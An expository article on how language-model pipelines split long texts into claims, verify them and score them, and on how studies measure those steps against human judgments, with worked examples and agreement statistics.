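# Validating how language models split and check claims against human judgments

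## How a text is split into claims, checked and scored

Claim-level evaluation is a family of methods for grading long texts, usually ones written by language models. One model, the decomposer, splits the text into claims. A claim is a short statement that a reader can judge true or false, or supported or unsupported, without the rest of the text. Another model, the verifier, checks whether each claim is true or supported by given evidence. The text's score is the share of claims that pass. Researchers often call this procedure "decompose-then-verify". They have used it on biographies, medical answers, summaries and critiques, which are texts that point out faults in an answer, a paper or an agent's actions.

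Long texts are split into claims because they are rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If a holistic judgment can only call the whole text right or wrong, a biography with one bad date gets the same mark as one that is false throughout. Splitting allows partial credit and shows where the error is. However, the score then depends on both the model that splits the text and the model that checks the claims, and an error by either is counted against whoever wrote the text.

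### A worked example

Suppose a research team publishes this short report (everything in the example is invented):

> We gave 20 students a cup of herbal tea every evening for two weeks and gave 20 other students nothing. Everyone kept a sleep diary. The tea drinkers slept 25 minutes longer on average. Three of them dropped out, and we left them out of the average. We conclude that the tea helps adults sleep.

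A model then writes a critique of it:

> The study followed only 40 students, so its conclusion about adults in general goes too far. It measured sleep only through the participants' own diaries, which may have exaggerated the effect. The report gives no margin of error for the 25-minute difference. It doesn't say how many people dropped out.

A careful decomposer turns the critique into six claims:

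1. The study followed only 40 students.
2. The study's conclusion about adults in general goes too far.
3. The study measured sleep only through the participants' own diaries.
4. Measuring sleep through diaries may have exaggerated the effect.
5. The report gives no margin of error for the 25-minute difference.
6. The report never says how many people dropped out.

The verifier compares each claim with the report. Claims 1, 3 and 5 can be checked directly against the text. Claims 2 and 4 take some judgment, because the report does not establish how far results from students generalize or how diaries affect reported sleep, but a reasonable reader would accept both. Claim 6 is wrong because the report does give the number, which is three. Claim precision is the share of extracted claims that the verifier judges correct, here 5/6, or 0.83.

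Precision leaves open how much the critique missed. To measure that, someone has to draw up a reference list, meaning the points that a complete critique should contain. People can write it, or a model can. For the tea study it might read:

- A. Students are a poor basis for a conclusion about adults in general.
- B. The participants reported their own sleep.
- C. The difference comes without a margin of error.
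- D. Leaving out the people who quit may have biased the average.
- E. The comparison group drank nothing, so any warm drink might have had the same effect.

A matcher, usually a model again, decides for each point whether the critique covers it. This critique covers A, B and C and misses D and E. Claim recall, the share of reference points that the matcher finds in the text, is therefore 3/5, or 0.60. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

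$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.83 \times 0.60}{0.83 + 0.60} \approx 0.70$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two. A critic who wrote only the sentence about the margin of error would get a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2. The ordinary average of those is 0.6, while F1 is 0.33. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) grade critiques with precision, recall and F1.

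### What can go wrong

All of that assumed that every step worked. Suppose instead that the decomposer returns the first five claims but omits the sixth. The sixth is then dropped content, meaning something the text asserts that appears in none of the extracted claims. The five extracted claims are all correct, so precision rises to 1.0, and the critique looks flawless because its one mistake never reached the verifier. If the decomposer had omitted a correct claim instead, precision would have fallen to 4/5.

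A decomposer can also produce a hallucinated subclaim, which is an extracted claim that is not in the text. For example, it might return a seventh claim, "The study had no comparison group," which the critic never made. The report describes a comparison group, so the verifier correctly rejects the claim, and the critic's precision falls to 5/7, or 0.71, because of the decomposer's error.

A subclaim should be judged by whether the text asserts it, not by whether it is true. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up sentence that calls the English mathematician Charles Babbage "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". "Charles Babbage was French" is a good subclaim even though it is false, because the verifier has to check it to find the error. The sentence doesn't mention engineering, so "Charles Babbage was an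 engineer" is a bad subclaim.

A decomposer can also change a claim's meaning by dropping a qualifier. The critic wrote that diaries *may* have exaggerated the effect. If the decomposer returns "Measuring sleep through diaries exaggerated the effect", that is also a hallucinated subclaim, because the critic never asserted it. Nothing in the report establishes this stronger claim, so a strict verifier rejects it and precision drops to 4/6. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) observed models omitting conditions and overgeneralizing in this way when splitting German administrative documents, where a missing "if" can change what a rule requires.

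The same claim could be extracted as "This may have exaggerated the effect." The verifier then cannot tell whether "this" refers to the diaries, the small sample or the handling of the people who quit. The annotation guidelines of *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) give "it happened on Jan 6, 2021" as an example of a statement that nobody can check, and tell annotators to replace such pronouns with the specific person, thing or event. This repair is usually called decontextualization.

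A claim can be missing context even when it has no unclear pronouns and reads well on its own. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which a guest, John Smith, defends government regulations. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier that searches for evidence might find Smith opposing regulation in health care and reject the claim, although the original sentence was accurate. They propose counting missing context as an error only when restoring it would change the verdict. By that test, a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount needs no added context, because only one court fits the description.

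Errors can also occur after the split. In a wrong verdict, the verifier misses the report's fourth sentence and accepts claim 6. Precision is then 1.0, the same as when the decomposer dropped that claim, so the score alone doesn't show which error occurred. In a wrong match, the matcher counts point D, about leaving out the people who quit, as covered because the critique also mentions people dropping out, even though the critic was making a different, mistaken complaint. This raises recall to 4/5 and F1 from 0.70 to 0.82.

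### Why omissions are harder to see than additions

An annotator can catch a claim the decomposer invented, such as "The study had no comparison group", by searching the critique for it and not finding it. Catching a dropped claim is harder because the annotator has to read the critique sentence by sentence and check whether the decomposer's list contains what each sentence asserts, which is close to redoing the split. A study that shows annotators only the extracted claims therefore cannot measure dropped content.

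Two groups have measured the size of this difference when the inspector is a model. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) added extra members to some answer keys and removed members from others. Model reviewers detected the extra members six to seven times as often as the missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on clean keys, the detection rate was 0.30 for extra members and 0.09 for missing ones, and the uncertainty interval for missing members includes zero.

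Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took clinical notes that a model had drafted or edited from a consultation transcript and paired each sound note with a copy containing one planted error. They measured how often a model judge scored the flawed note lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions did not produce usable detection. It helped to have a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, which is the recall procedure from the tea example with the reference list taken from the source text. Even so, their pipeline flagged only about a quarter of the notes with an omission, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

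People may have less trouble than models with omissions relative to other errors. Fox and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other planted errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason not to assume that the models' numbers apply to human inspectors. Looking for omissions still takes human inspectors extra reading, which good annotation design tries to reduce. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) had annotators check peer reviews that a model had turned into lists of items, and showed them each review sentence matched to its counterpart in the list. It also showed them the review sentences with no counterpart, as possible omissions, and the list sentences with no source, as possible hallucinations. If the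 matching is right, annotators can see each possible omission on the screen and accept or dispute it.

### From summary grading to FActScore

Researchers scored texts by small units of content before language models could do the splitting. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the pyramid method for grading summaries in 2004. Annotators read several human-written summaries of the same material and mark the content units, which are pieces of information that different summaries may word differently. Units that more of the summaries share get more weight. Annotators then look for these units in a new summary and score it by the weights of the ones they find. People did all of this by hand, and the labor limited the method to small experiments.

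Min and colleagues carried the unit over to factual accuracy. Their metric, FActScore, takes a model's answer $y$, breaks it into a set $A_y$ of "atomic facts", each a short sentence with one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues tested the metric on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because biographies consist mostly of specific, checkable statements and Wikipedia is reasonably consistent about people. They first had humans judge the facts, at about $4 per biography, with 26 to 41 facts in each. They then automated both steps, using one model to split each biography into facts and another to label each fact with the help of passages retrieved from Wikipedia.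 In their tests, the best automatic variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

FActScore measures only precision, so a model may score higher by writing fewer facts or declining hard questions. Min and colleagues themselves show a biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but never explains how she became queen.

The formula also gives every fact the same weight, so the score depends on how finely the decomposer splits the text. If it had divided claim 1 of the tea critique into "The study followed only 40 people" and "The people in the study were students", precision would have been 6/7 instead of 5/6 for the same critique. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson divide a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags by state, and show that one could keep splitting until one of the claims is "California exists".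 Schmidt and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines for splitting and revised them several times, but agreement still varied widely, whether they compared two people, two models, or a person with a model.

One response is to keep the split and change the weights. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to veterinary answers and has a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong. It sets the weights so that, when all five levels are equally common, claims at the most dangerous level make up half the score. An unsupported drug dose then lowers the score far more than an unsupported publication year.

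### Human judgments and how to measure agreement with them

A claim-level human judgment is a label that a person gives to one item. To test the decomposer, the person judges whether the text asserts a given claim. To test the verifier, they judge whether the claim is correct or whether the evidence supports it. To test the matcher, they judge whether the text covers a given reference point. Researchers call the label a gold label when they score a model against it.

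The exact wording of the question can change the label a claim gets. Kartáč and colleagues asked veterinary experts and students to answer yes or no to whether the cited excerpts support a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. A true claim with a bad citation therefore gets a "no". In Min and colleagues' study, human annotators labelled claims "Supported", "Not-supported" or "Irrelevant", using Wikipedia as the authority.

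Suppose that a person and a verifier have both judged the same 200 claims:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 162 | 6 | 168 |
| Verifier rejects | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The verifier and the human agree on 162 + 14 = 176 claims, or 88%. A verifier that accepted every claim would agree with the human on 180, or 90%. When most claims are correct, as in this table, raw agreement mostly measures how often the verifier accepts claims.

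Sensitivity and specificity measure the verifier's performance on correct and incorrect claims separately. Sensitivity is the share of correct claims that the verifier accepts, here 162/180, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of incorrect claims that it rejects, here 14/20, or 0.70. The verifier that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0, which shows that it catches no errors. In the table, 18 of the 32 claims that the verifier rejects are correct, so anyone who treated every rejected claim as an error would be wrong more often than right.

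Cohen's kappa keeps to a single number and subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement between two raters who label at random, each at their own usual rate (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). The human calls 90% of the claims correct and the verifier accepts 84%, so $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.84 + 0.10 \times 0.16 = 0.772$, and kappa is $(0.88 - 0.772)/(1 - 0.772)$, about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the verifier that accepts everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

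One weakness of kappa is that it changes with the share of claims that are correct. If the same verifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, checks a set in which half the claims are incorrect, raw agreement falls to 80% but kappa rises to 0.60. In a set where 98% of the claims are correct, agreement is about 90% but kappa is only 0.18. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats this as a known paradox, which appears when one outcome is very common or when a rater strongly favours one label. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare without knowing the share of correct claims in each.

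Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing a model judge by balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, instead of kappa. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75) and is better for their purpose of detecting differences between models in how often they break the rule. They add that correcting for chance, as kappa does, makes no sense when the truth is known.

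At claim level, though, the "truth" is usually another person's opinion, so kappa is still useful for measuring how far two people agree before their labels are used to evaluate a model. Min and colleagues had two annotators label a tenth of their data and report raw agreement of 88% to 96%, depending on which model wrote the biographies. Those texts contained a fair mix of supported and unsupported facts, so chance alone would have produced much lower agreement. The same percentages would mean much less for texts with almost no errors.

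Having few incorrect claims also makes the estimate of a verifier's specificity imprecise. In the table above, only 20 of the 200 claims are incorrect, and the 95% interval around the specificity of 0.70 runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. Labelling another hundred claims of the same kind would add only about ten incorrect ones.

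## Human inspection of how models split text into claims

The direct way to find a decomposer's errors is to read its claims beside the text they came from. This is slow, so the samples are small. Researchers report fault rates that are hard to reconcile at first sight, ranging from one claim in 410 to one text segment in eleven.

### Two groups inspect their own decomposers

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared methods for predicting which claims in a long answer are wrong. Most of the methods sample more answers to the same prompt and check whether they agree. Many also start from a list of claims, so the comparison depended on splitting the answers well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, split the answers into claims. Two of the authors checked 410 of these claims from 15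 answers, three each on people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

Of the 410 claims, one (0.2%) misstated the answer. Another thirteen (3.2%) were accurate, but a reader could not interpret them without the surrounding text. The inspectors also found three claims in the answers that were missing from the list, so recall was about 99.3%.

Those answers are easy for a decomposer to split. The prompts were for a biography or some facts about a mountain, and models tend to respond with plain statements that leave little to distort. The inspectors were looking for objective factual errors, and it isn't clear whether they would have counted a lost "may" or "because" as one. The effective sample size is also closer to 15 answers than to 410 claims, because claims from one answer share a topic and a style. If the three missing claims came from different answers, one answer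 in five was incomplete.

A claim can be faithful to the source text and still be useless for the checking step, and comparing it with the source would not reveal this problem. One method that Bouchard and colleagues tested turns each claim into a question and measures how consistently the model answers it. The decomposer can correctly extract "Katherine Ryan was an actor" from a sentence that calls her a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. But the natural question, what her profession was, has five correct answers, so inconsistent answers no longer indicate an error.

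Kartáč and colleagues inspected harder prose. Their veterinary answers cite journal excerpts and are full of doses, comparisons, reasons and caveats. Gemini 3 Flash split each segment, usually about a sentence, and received the preceding text up to the last heading as context. The authors examined 120 random segments and found faults in 11, or 9%:

- Five segments had "semantic drifts", which slightly changed the meaning.
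- In three, the decomposer had not split the text far enough.
- Two left a reference such as "the same cohort" unresolved.
- One produced uninformative claims, such as a claim that the evidence was "of high certainty".

They found no hallucinations and no omissions.

The 9% is a share of segments, while the 0.2% is a share of claims. The full veterinary dataset has 4,986 claims in 1,200 segments, so 120 segments hold about 500 claims. If each faulty segment contained one bad claim, the rate would be about 2% of claims. Three of the 11 faults concern only the size of the claims. In one, a single claim gives both a drug's dose (10 mg/kg) and its frequency (every 12 hours), so the whole claim fails if an excerpt supports only the dose. The complaint is reasonable, but the claim is true to the text, and Bouchard and colleagues would not have counted it as an error.

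### Should the "semantic drifts" count as hallucinated subclaims?

Since a claim whose meaning has shifted counts as a hallucinated subclaim, finding five drifts and no hallucinations looks contradictory. Kartáč and colleagues print all five cases, so it is possible to sort them again:

| What the answer asserted | What the decomposer returned | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced age combined with a brain lesion means a higher risk of early death | The combination raises the risk, and so does each factor alone | Hallucinated subclaims (two) |
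| Evidence for low-dose ketamine against colic in horses is limited | Among other claims, that low-dose ketamine is in use against colic | Hallucinated subclaim |
| Dogs given no antimicrobials recovered well, which underscores that supportive care is usually enough | The recovery and the conclusion, with nothing connecting them | Dropped content |
| Ponazuril is a credible option because of its chemistry and its behaviour in the body | The conclusion and the reasons, without the "because" | Dropped content |
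| The literature calls for two kinds of further study of the drug maropitant | Both calls, plus a vaguer version of the second | Arguably only a repetition |

Two segments therefore contain a total of three hallucinated subclaims, about 0.6% of the roughly 500 claims. Two other segments lost something the answer asserted. The finding of no hallucinations and no omissions holds only if "hallucination" means a claim invented outright and "omission" means a whole missing fact.

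Both kinds of drift can mislead a verifier. If the cited excerpt is about old age and brain lesions in combination, a strict verifier rejects the claim about age alone, and the answer loses points for something its writer never asserted. If a "because" is lost, the verifier checks the reasons and the conclusion separately but not whether the reasons support the conclusion, so an answer can pass with true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. This could matter a good deal for critiques, which consist largely of such links, as in "the study followed only 40 students, *so* its conclusion about adults goes too far."

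### What correcting the faults did to the scores

Kartáč and colleagues also measured how much the faults affected the scores by rewriting the 11 faulty splits by hand and running the rest of the pipeline on the corrected claims. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the excerpts support more of the segment, weighted by potential harm. The mean absolute change was 0.07 across the 11 segments (95% interval 0.022 to 0.118) and 0.006 across all 120 segments.

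Correcting the faulty splits left four of the 11 scores unchanged, lowered five and raised two. The largest change was in a segment whose score fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.733. The mean signed change was −0.037, so the faulty splits had, if anything, inflated the scores, but 11 cases are too few to establish a tendency.

For comparing average scores across systems, 0.006 is negligible. It is less reassuring for flagging individual unsupported statements, a use that Kartáč and colleagues propose, because the segment with the perfect score would have gone unflagged. The exercise also covers only faults that the inspectors noticed, so any omission they overlooked went uncorrected. And they repaired one decomposer's output, which is a smaller change than switching to a different decomposer, as in experiments covered later.

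### What zero omissions in 120 segments can rule out

Suppose that a share $p$ of all segments has an omission and that inspectors catch every one. The chance of seeing none in 120 segments is then $(1-p)^{120}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.025$$

Even if the inspectors caught every omission, the true omission rate could be as high as about 2.5% of segments. If they caught only a share $d$ of the omissions, the upper bound rises to roughly $0.025/d$, which is 5% if they caught half and 10% if they caught a quarter. Physicians caught about a quarter of planted omissions in the messaging experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, but researchers comparing one sentence with four claims presumably do better, so 10% is pessimistic. If the two lost links count as omissions, the sample has two omissions instead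 of none, and the upper bound is about 5% even with perfect inspectors.

Researchers could measure the catch rate $d$ by deleting a known claim from some of the lists before the inspectors see them and counting how many of the deletions the inspectors report. They could then present a result of zero omissions alongside an estimate of the share of omissions the inspectors would have caught.

### A blinded comparison of four decomposers

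In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) had four methods split the same 25 model-written answers, which yielded 429 sentences to annotate. One method was their own, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained for the task. The others were a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the FActScore prompt, and VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. Three co-authors labelled the results independently, and the majority label was used. Because inspectors may judge their own system's output too favourably, the co-authors did not know which method had produced each result.

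They gave yes-or-no judgments on five criteria. For each subclaim, they judged whether someone could check it, whether it was faithful to the sentence it came from, and whether it was clear on its own. For each sentence, they judged whether the subclaims together captured every verifiable fact and whether any repeated another.

Under the guidelines, a faithful decomposition must do more than avoid factual errors. It must preserve any causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relationship in the sentence, as well as any attribution to a source. Losing either of the links in the veterinary answers would therefore count as a failure of faithfulness. However, "The Fed raised interest rates in March" counts as a faithful simplification of a sentence that also gives the size of the rise, 0.25%. Omitting that figure would count against completeness instead.

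The small trained model scored well on all five criteria and beat the 405-billion-parameter model on most of them. The FActScore prompt matched the small model on completeness but scored close to zero on uniqueness. It produced many overlapping subclaims and trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". A decomposer can evidently avoid omissions by stating everything several times, but this distorts a precision score, because a fact that appears in three subclaims counts three times.

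More useful for judging the other inspections is how often the three annotators agreed:

| Criterion | All three agree | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 93% | 0.9 |
| Checkable | 82% | 0.7 |
| Clear on its own | 81% | 0.7 |
| Complete | 81% | 0.5 |
| Faithful | 74% | 0.5 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Agreement was lowest on the two criteria that correspond to hallucinated subclaims and dropped content. The raters were experts in language processing who had written rules and only two options, yet they were not unanimous on faithfulness about a quarter of the time. A fault rate from one or two inspectors could therefore change noticeably with different inspectors, in addition to any sampling error.

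Blinding has limits here too. On the test sets Magomere and colleagues used, the FActScore prompt produced an average of 23 subclaims per input and their own model produced 8, so an annotator who knew the methods could often have guessed which method produced which list. The human judgment of completeness still adds a check for facts that the decomposer left out entirely. The training lacked this check, because the model judge scored each subclaim on a checklist that covered only missing qualifiers, unclear references and unsupported additions.

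### When a model does the inspecting

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied how varied language models' claims about a topic are. They used Llama 3.1 70B to split 1.7 million answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million claims. This was far too much text for people to inspect, so they built a model judge to choose between three versions of the prompt, and tested the judge against human judgments.

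Two annotators, who did not know which prompt had produced the claims, rated the quality of 100 examples from 1 to 5 and counted the missing claims in 100. Their judgments correlated at 0.74 for quality and 0.58 for missing claims. A third annotator labelled the cases where they disagreed, and discussion produced a final set of labels. The model judge's scores correlated with these labels at 0.60 for quality and 0.68 for missing claims.

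Squaring the correlations shows that the judge's ratings account for only 36% of the variation in the human quality labels and 46% of the variation in the missing counts. The quality figure may make the judge look worse than it is. If most splits deserve nearly full marks, as the judge's own averages suggest, there is little variation to predict, and small disagreements lower the correlation. The figure for missing claims may overstate the judge's accuracy, because correlation ignores consistent bias. A judge that always reported exactly half of the missing claims would correlate perfectly with people. An undercount is quite likely, since Chen and colleagues found that model reviewers notice extra items far more often than missing ones.

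With that caution, the judge's ratings of 6,000 examples point to a trade-off:

| Prompt | Quality (1 to 5) | Missing claims per example |
|---|---|---|
| Short request for a list of independent facts | 4.58 | 0.06 |
| Longer prompt with warnings to be faithful and stay on topic | 4.67 | 0.24 |
| The longer prompt with three worked examples | 4.69 | 0.25 |

The prompts with warnings produced slightly better claims but missed four times as many. Some of the missing claims may reflect disagreement about what is on topic, since the longer prompts excluded off-topic claims. Wright and colleagues chose the third prompt because fidelity mattered more to them, and they later discarded some of the claims anyway to make their samples comparable. That choice is riskier for scoring precision, because missing claims distort the score unless they are correct about as often as the claims that remain.

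### Claimify's three tests

Metropolitansky and Larson tried to define a good split precisely enough for a model to check it at scale. They built a decomposer called Claimify and proposed three tests for comparing it with other decomposers.

An extracted claim passes the entailment test if it must be true whenever the source text is true. The test would reject the claim that old age alone raises the risk of early death, but it would miss a lost "because", since the reasons and the conclusion each follow from the original sentence.

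The coverage test checks for information lost when a sentence is split into claims. A model breaks the sentence into pieces of information, called elements, labels each as verifiable or unverifiable, and checks which ones the claims cover. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the numbers of stars and stripes, and one unverifiable element, that the flag is iconic. A decomposer that returns one claim about the number of stars and one about the number of stripes covers both verifiable elements and leaves out the unverifiable one. A decomposer that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" misses both verifiable elements and includes the unverifiable one. A test that only checked whether the decomposer extracted anything from the sentence would rate the two equally.

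This test only checks one split against another, so it can't detect a detail that both the decomposer and the model listing the elements overlook. A human inspector can also miss that detail, but at least isn't a language model trained on much the same text as the decomposer.

The third test applies the rule, described earlier, that lost context matters only if it changes the verdict. A model first writes $c_{max}$, a version of the claim $c$ with as much context as possible. The system then searches for evidence separately for each version and checks what the evidence supports:

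| Evidence for $c$ supports $c$ | Evidence for $c_{max}$ supports $c_{max}$ | Evidence for $c$ also supports $c_{max}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Yes | Yes | No | Bad if the reasons matter |
| Yes | No | Yes | Good |
| Yes | No | No | Bad |
| No | Yes | Not checked | Bad |
| No | No | Not checked | Good |

A claim that already has its full context passes without a search. The second row describes a claim that passes for the wrong reason. A decomposer might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence calling Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A search for the extracted claim could find a John Miller who designs buildings, while a search for the full version finds the political adviser Stephen Miller. Both verdicts are "supported", but the evidence for the first is unrelated to the original sentence.

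This definition is practical, and annotators don't have to make a vague judgment about how much context is enough. But it also makes the result depend on the search engine and the verifier, so the same split could pass with one search engine and fail with another.

Metropolitansky and Larson report that human review validated the automated tests. They also collected human labels on a simpler question, whether a sentence contains any factual claim. Three annotators, one of them an author, labelled 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft Copilot. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa, on the same scale), was only 0.44 in the first practice round. After discussion and a second practice round, it reached 0.72 overall and 0.86 for labels the annotators felt confident about. These labels can be used to check whether a decomposer skipped a sentence it should have used,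 but not whether it lost part of one.

Claimify deliberately omits some content. When a sentence has two possible readings and the context doesn't settle which is right, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the underlying model. There is a good case for this policy, because a wrong reading would attribute to the writer a claim they never made. But the policy also benefits writers whose ambiguous sentences are wrong, and an inspector who didn't know about it would record each discarded sentence as an omission.

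### Claims written by people

These studies all start from a model's list of claims, but people can also write the claims without seeing one. To begin building FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking dataset, annotators read a sentence from Wikipedia, with the neighbouring sentences and page title for context, and wrote two to five claims based on it. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2025), in *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking*, turned this material into FEVERFact, which pairs 4,400 sentences with about 17,000 human-written claims.

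The researchers first had to work out which claims belonged to which sentence, because the file linking them was lost when a storage folder was deleted. For each group of claims, they took the most likely Wikipedia article and had a model find the sentence that entailed the most claims in the group. They checked 89 of the reconstructed pairs by hand, and in 94.4% of them the whole group could have come from the chosen sentence.

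The human-written claims in FEVERFact are far from complete. Ullrich and colleagues found that they contained only about 67% of the words that belong to names in the source sentences. This mostly reflects the instructions, which limited annotators to five claims (they wrote a median of four), though an inspector would call a decomposer poor if it lost a third of the names. FEVERFact therefore can't serve as a standard of completeness. A decomposer that extracted everything would lose points on focus, the share of its information that the human claims also contain.

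Ullrich and colleagues also propose automated measures. To test whether a claim can be understood without its context, they run it through a model that rewrites sentences to stand alone, and the claim passes if the model leaves it unchanged. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount would probably fail this test, although it passes the one that Metropolitansky and Larson propose. They also had people grade a blinded sample of generated claims. The automated measures came very close to the human grades, and on the hardest measure the models ranked in the same order. This supports using the measures to choose between decomposers, which requires less accuracy than a verdict on a single claim.

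### Why the reported fault rates differ

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions of a fault. The earlier claim that low-dose ketamine is in use against colic was extracted from a sentence about how limited the evidence is. It would fail the entailment test, and it is unfaithful under the guidelines of Magomere and colleagues. Wright and colleagues give 3 out of 5 to claims that a reader could infer from the text but that it doesn't state, so their annotators might have given this one a 3 or less. Kartáč and colleagues call it a drift. An inspector looking only for objective factual errors might accept it.

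The type of text also affects how well models split it. Schmidt and colleagues saw models drop conditions from administrative documents, whereas biographies contain few conditions to drop. Medical answers also seem difficult to split. Kartáč and colleagues cite an earlier study, MedScore, in which the FActScore method produced many redundant, incomplete or hallucinated claims from medical text, while the more selective VeriScore often omitted information.

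The lowest rates also come from authors who inspected their own pipelines and needed them to be sound. Nothing suggests that they were careless, but the disagreement among the blinded annotators shows that borderline cases are common, and an author who expects a good split may judge those cases leniently.

The samples are small. The 95% interval for 11 faulty segments in 120 is about 5% to 16%. For one error in 410 claims, the upper limit is about 1.4%, or higher if errors tend to occur together in the same answer. With the veterinary drifts sorted as above, about 0.6% of the subclaims in that inspection are hallucinated, which is well within that range. The two inspections are therefore consistent on this kind of error, and the rate for these decomposers on ordinary expository prose is probably around 1% or lower.

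The studies agree less on how often models miss claims. Bouchard and colleagues found three missing claims in 15 answers, which contain roughly 80 sentences judging by their averages, so the rate is about one per 27 sentences. According to the model judge that Wright and colleagues used, the prompt they chose missed about one claim per 12 sentences, and their shortest prompt missed about one per 50. At one per 27, the 120 veterinary segments would have had four or five missing claims, but the inspectors found none. Gemini 3 Flash may miss fewer claims than the older models, the extra context may have helped, or the inspectors may have overlooked some.

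## Human relabelling of model verdicts on single claims

A verifier can still give wrong verdicts when the text has been split perfectly. Its overall agreement with human judgments shows how often it is wrong, but not whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects claims. If one verifier wrongly accepts 10% of all claims and another wrongly rejects 10%, both agree with people 90% of the time, but the first scores texts too high and the second too low.

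### Two early studies with opposite results

*Factcheck-Bench*, from 2023, covers 661 factual claims in 94 ChatGPT answers, which the researchers picked because they were likely to contain errors. Annotators worked in pairs and settled their disagreements at each step before moving on to the next. They corrected the model's split of each answer before judging any claims. A search system supplied five passages per claim. When those weren't enough to judge a claim, the annotators looked for evidence themselves. They had to do this for a third of the claims, including 76 of the 159 that turned out to be false.

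The researchers then ran several verifiers of the time on the same claims:

| Verifier, with web search | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of rejected claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.56 | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.62 | 37% |
| Perplexity.ai | 0.73 | 0.76 | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 52% |

All four verifiers accepted some false claims and rejected some true ones. GPT-4 caught the most false claims but also rejected 29% of the true ones. Because most of the claims were true, nearly half of its rejections were mistakes, and for the other three the figure was about 60%. Many of these mistakes were probably due to missing evidence. The verifiers had only what an automatic search returned, while the people could keep looking.

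The errors go in the opposite direction when people and models read the same evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, gave annotators and models the same search results for 320 claims and asked whether the results supported each claim. The annotators found support for 176. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.841 on supported claims and 0.731 on unsupported ones. For supported claims, F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that the model accepts.

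The direction of the errors follows from these two numbers. Let $a$ be the number of claims GPT-4o rightly accepted, $r$ the number it rightly rejected and $e$ the number it got wrong. Then

$$\frac{2a}{2a+e} = 0.841, \qquad \frac{2r}{2r+e} = 0.731, \qquad a + r + e = 320,$$

which gives $a \approx 169$, $r \approx 87$ and $e \approx 64$. GPT-4o therefore accepted 169 of the 176 supported claims (sensitivity 0.96) but rejected only 87 of the 144 unsupported ones (specificity 0.60). Of its 64 errors, 57 were wrong acceptances. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus gives 0.92 and 0.67.

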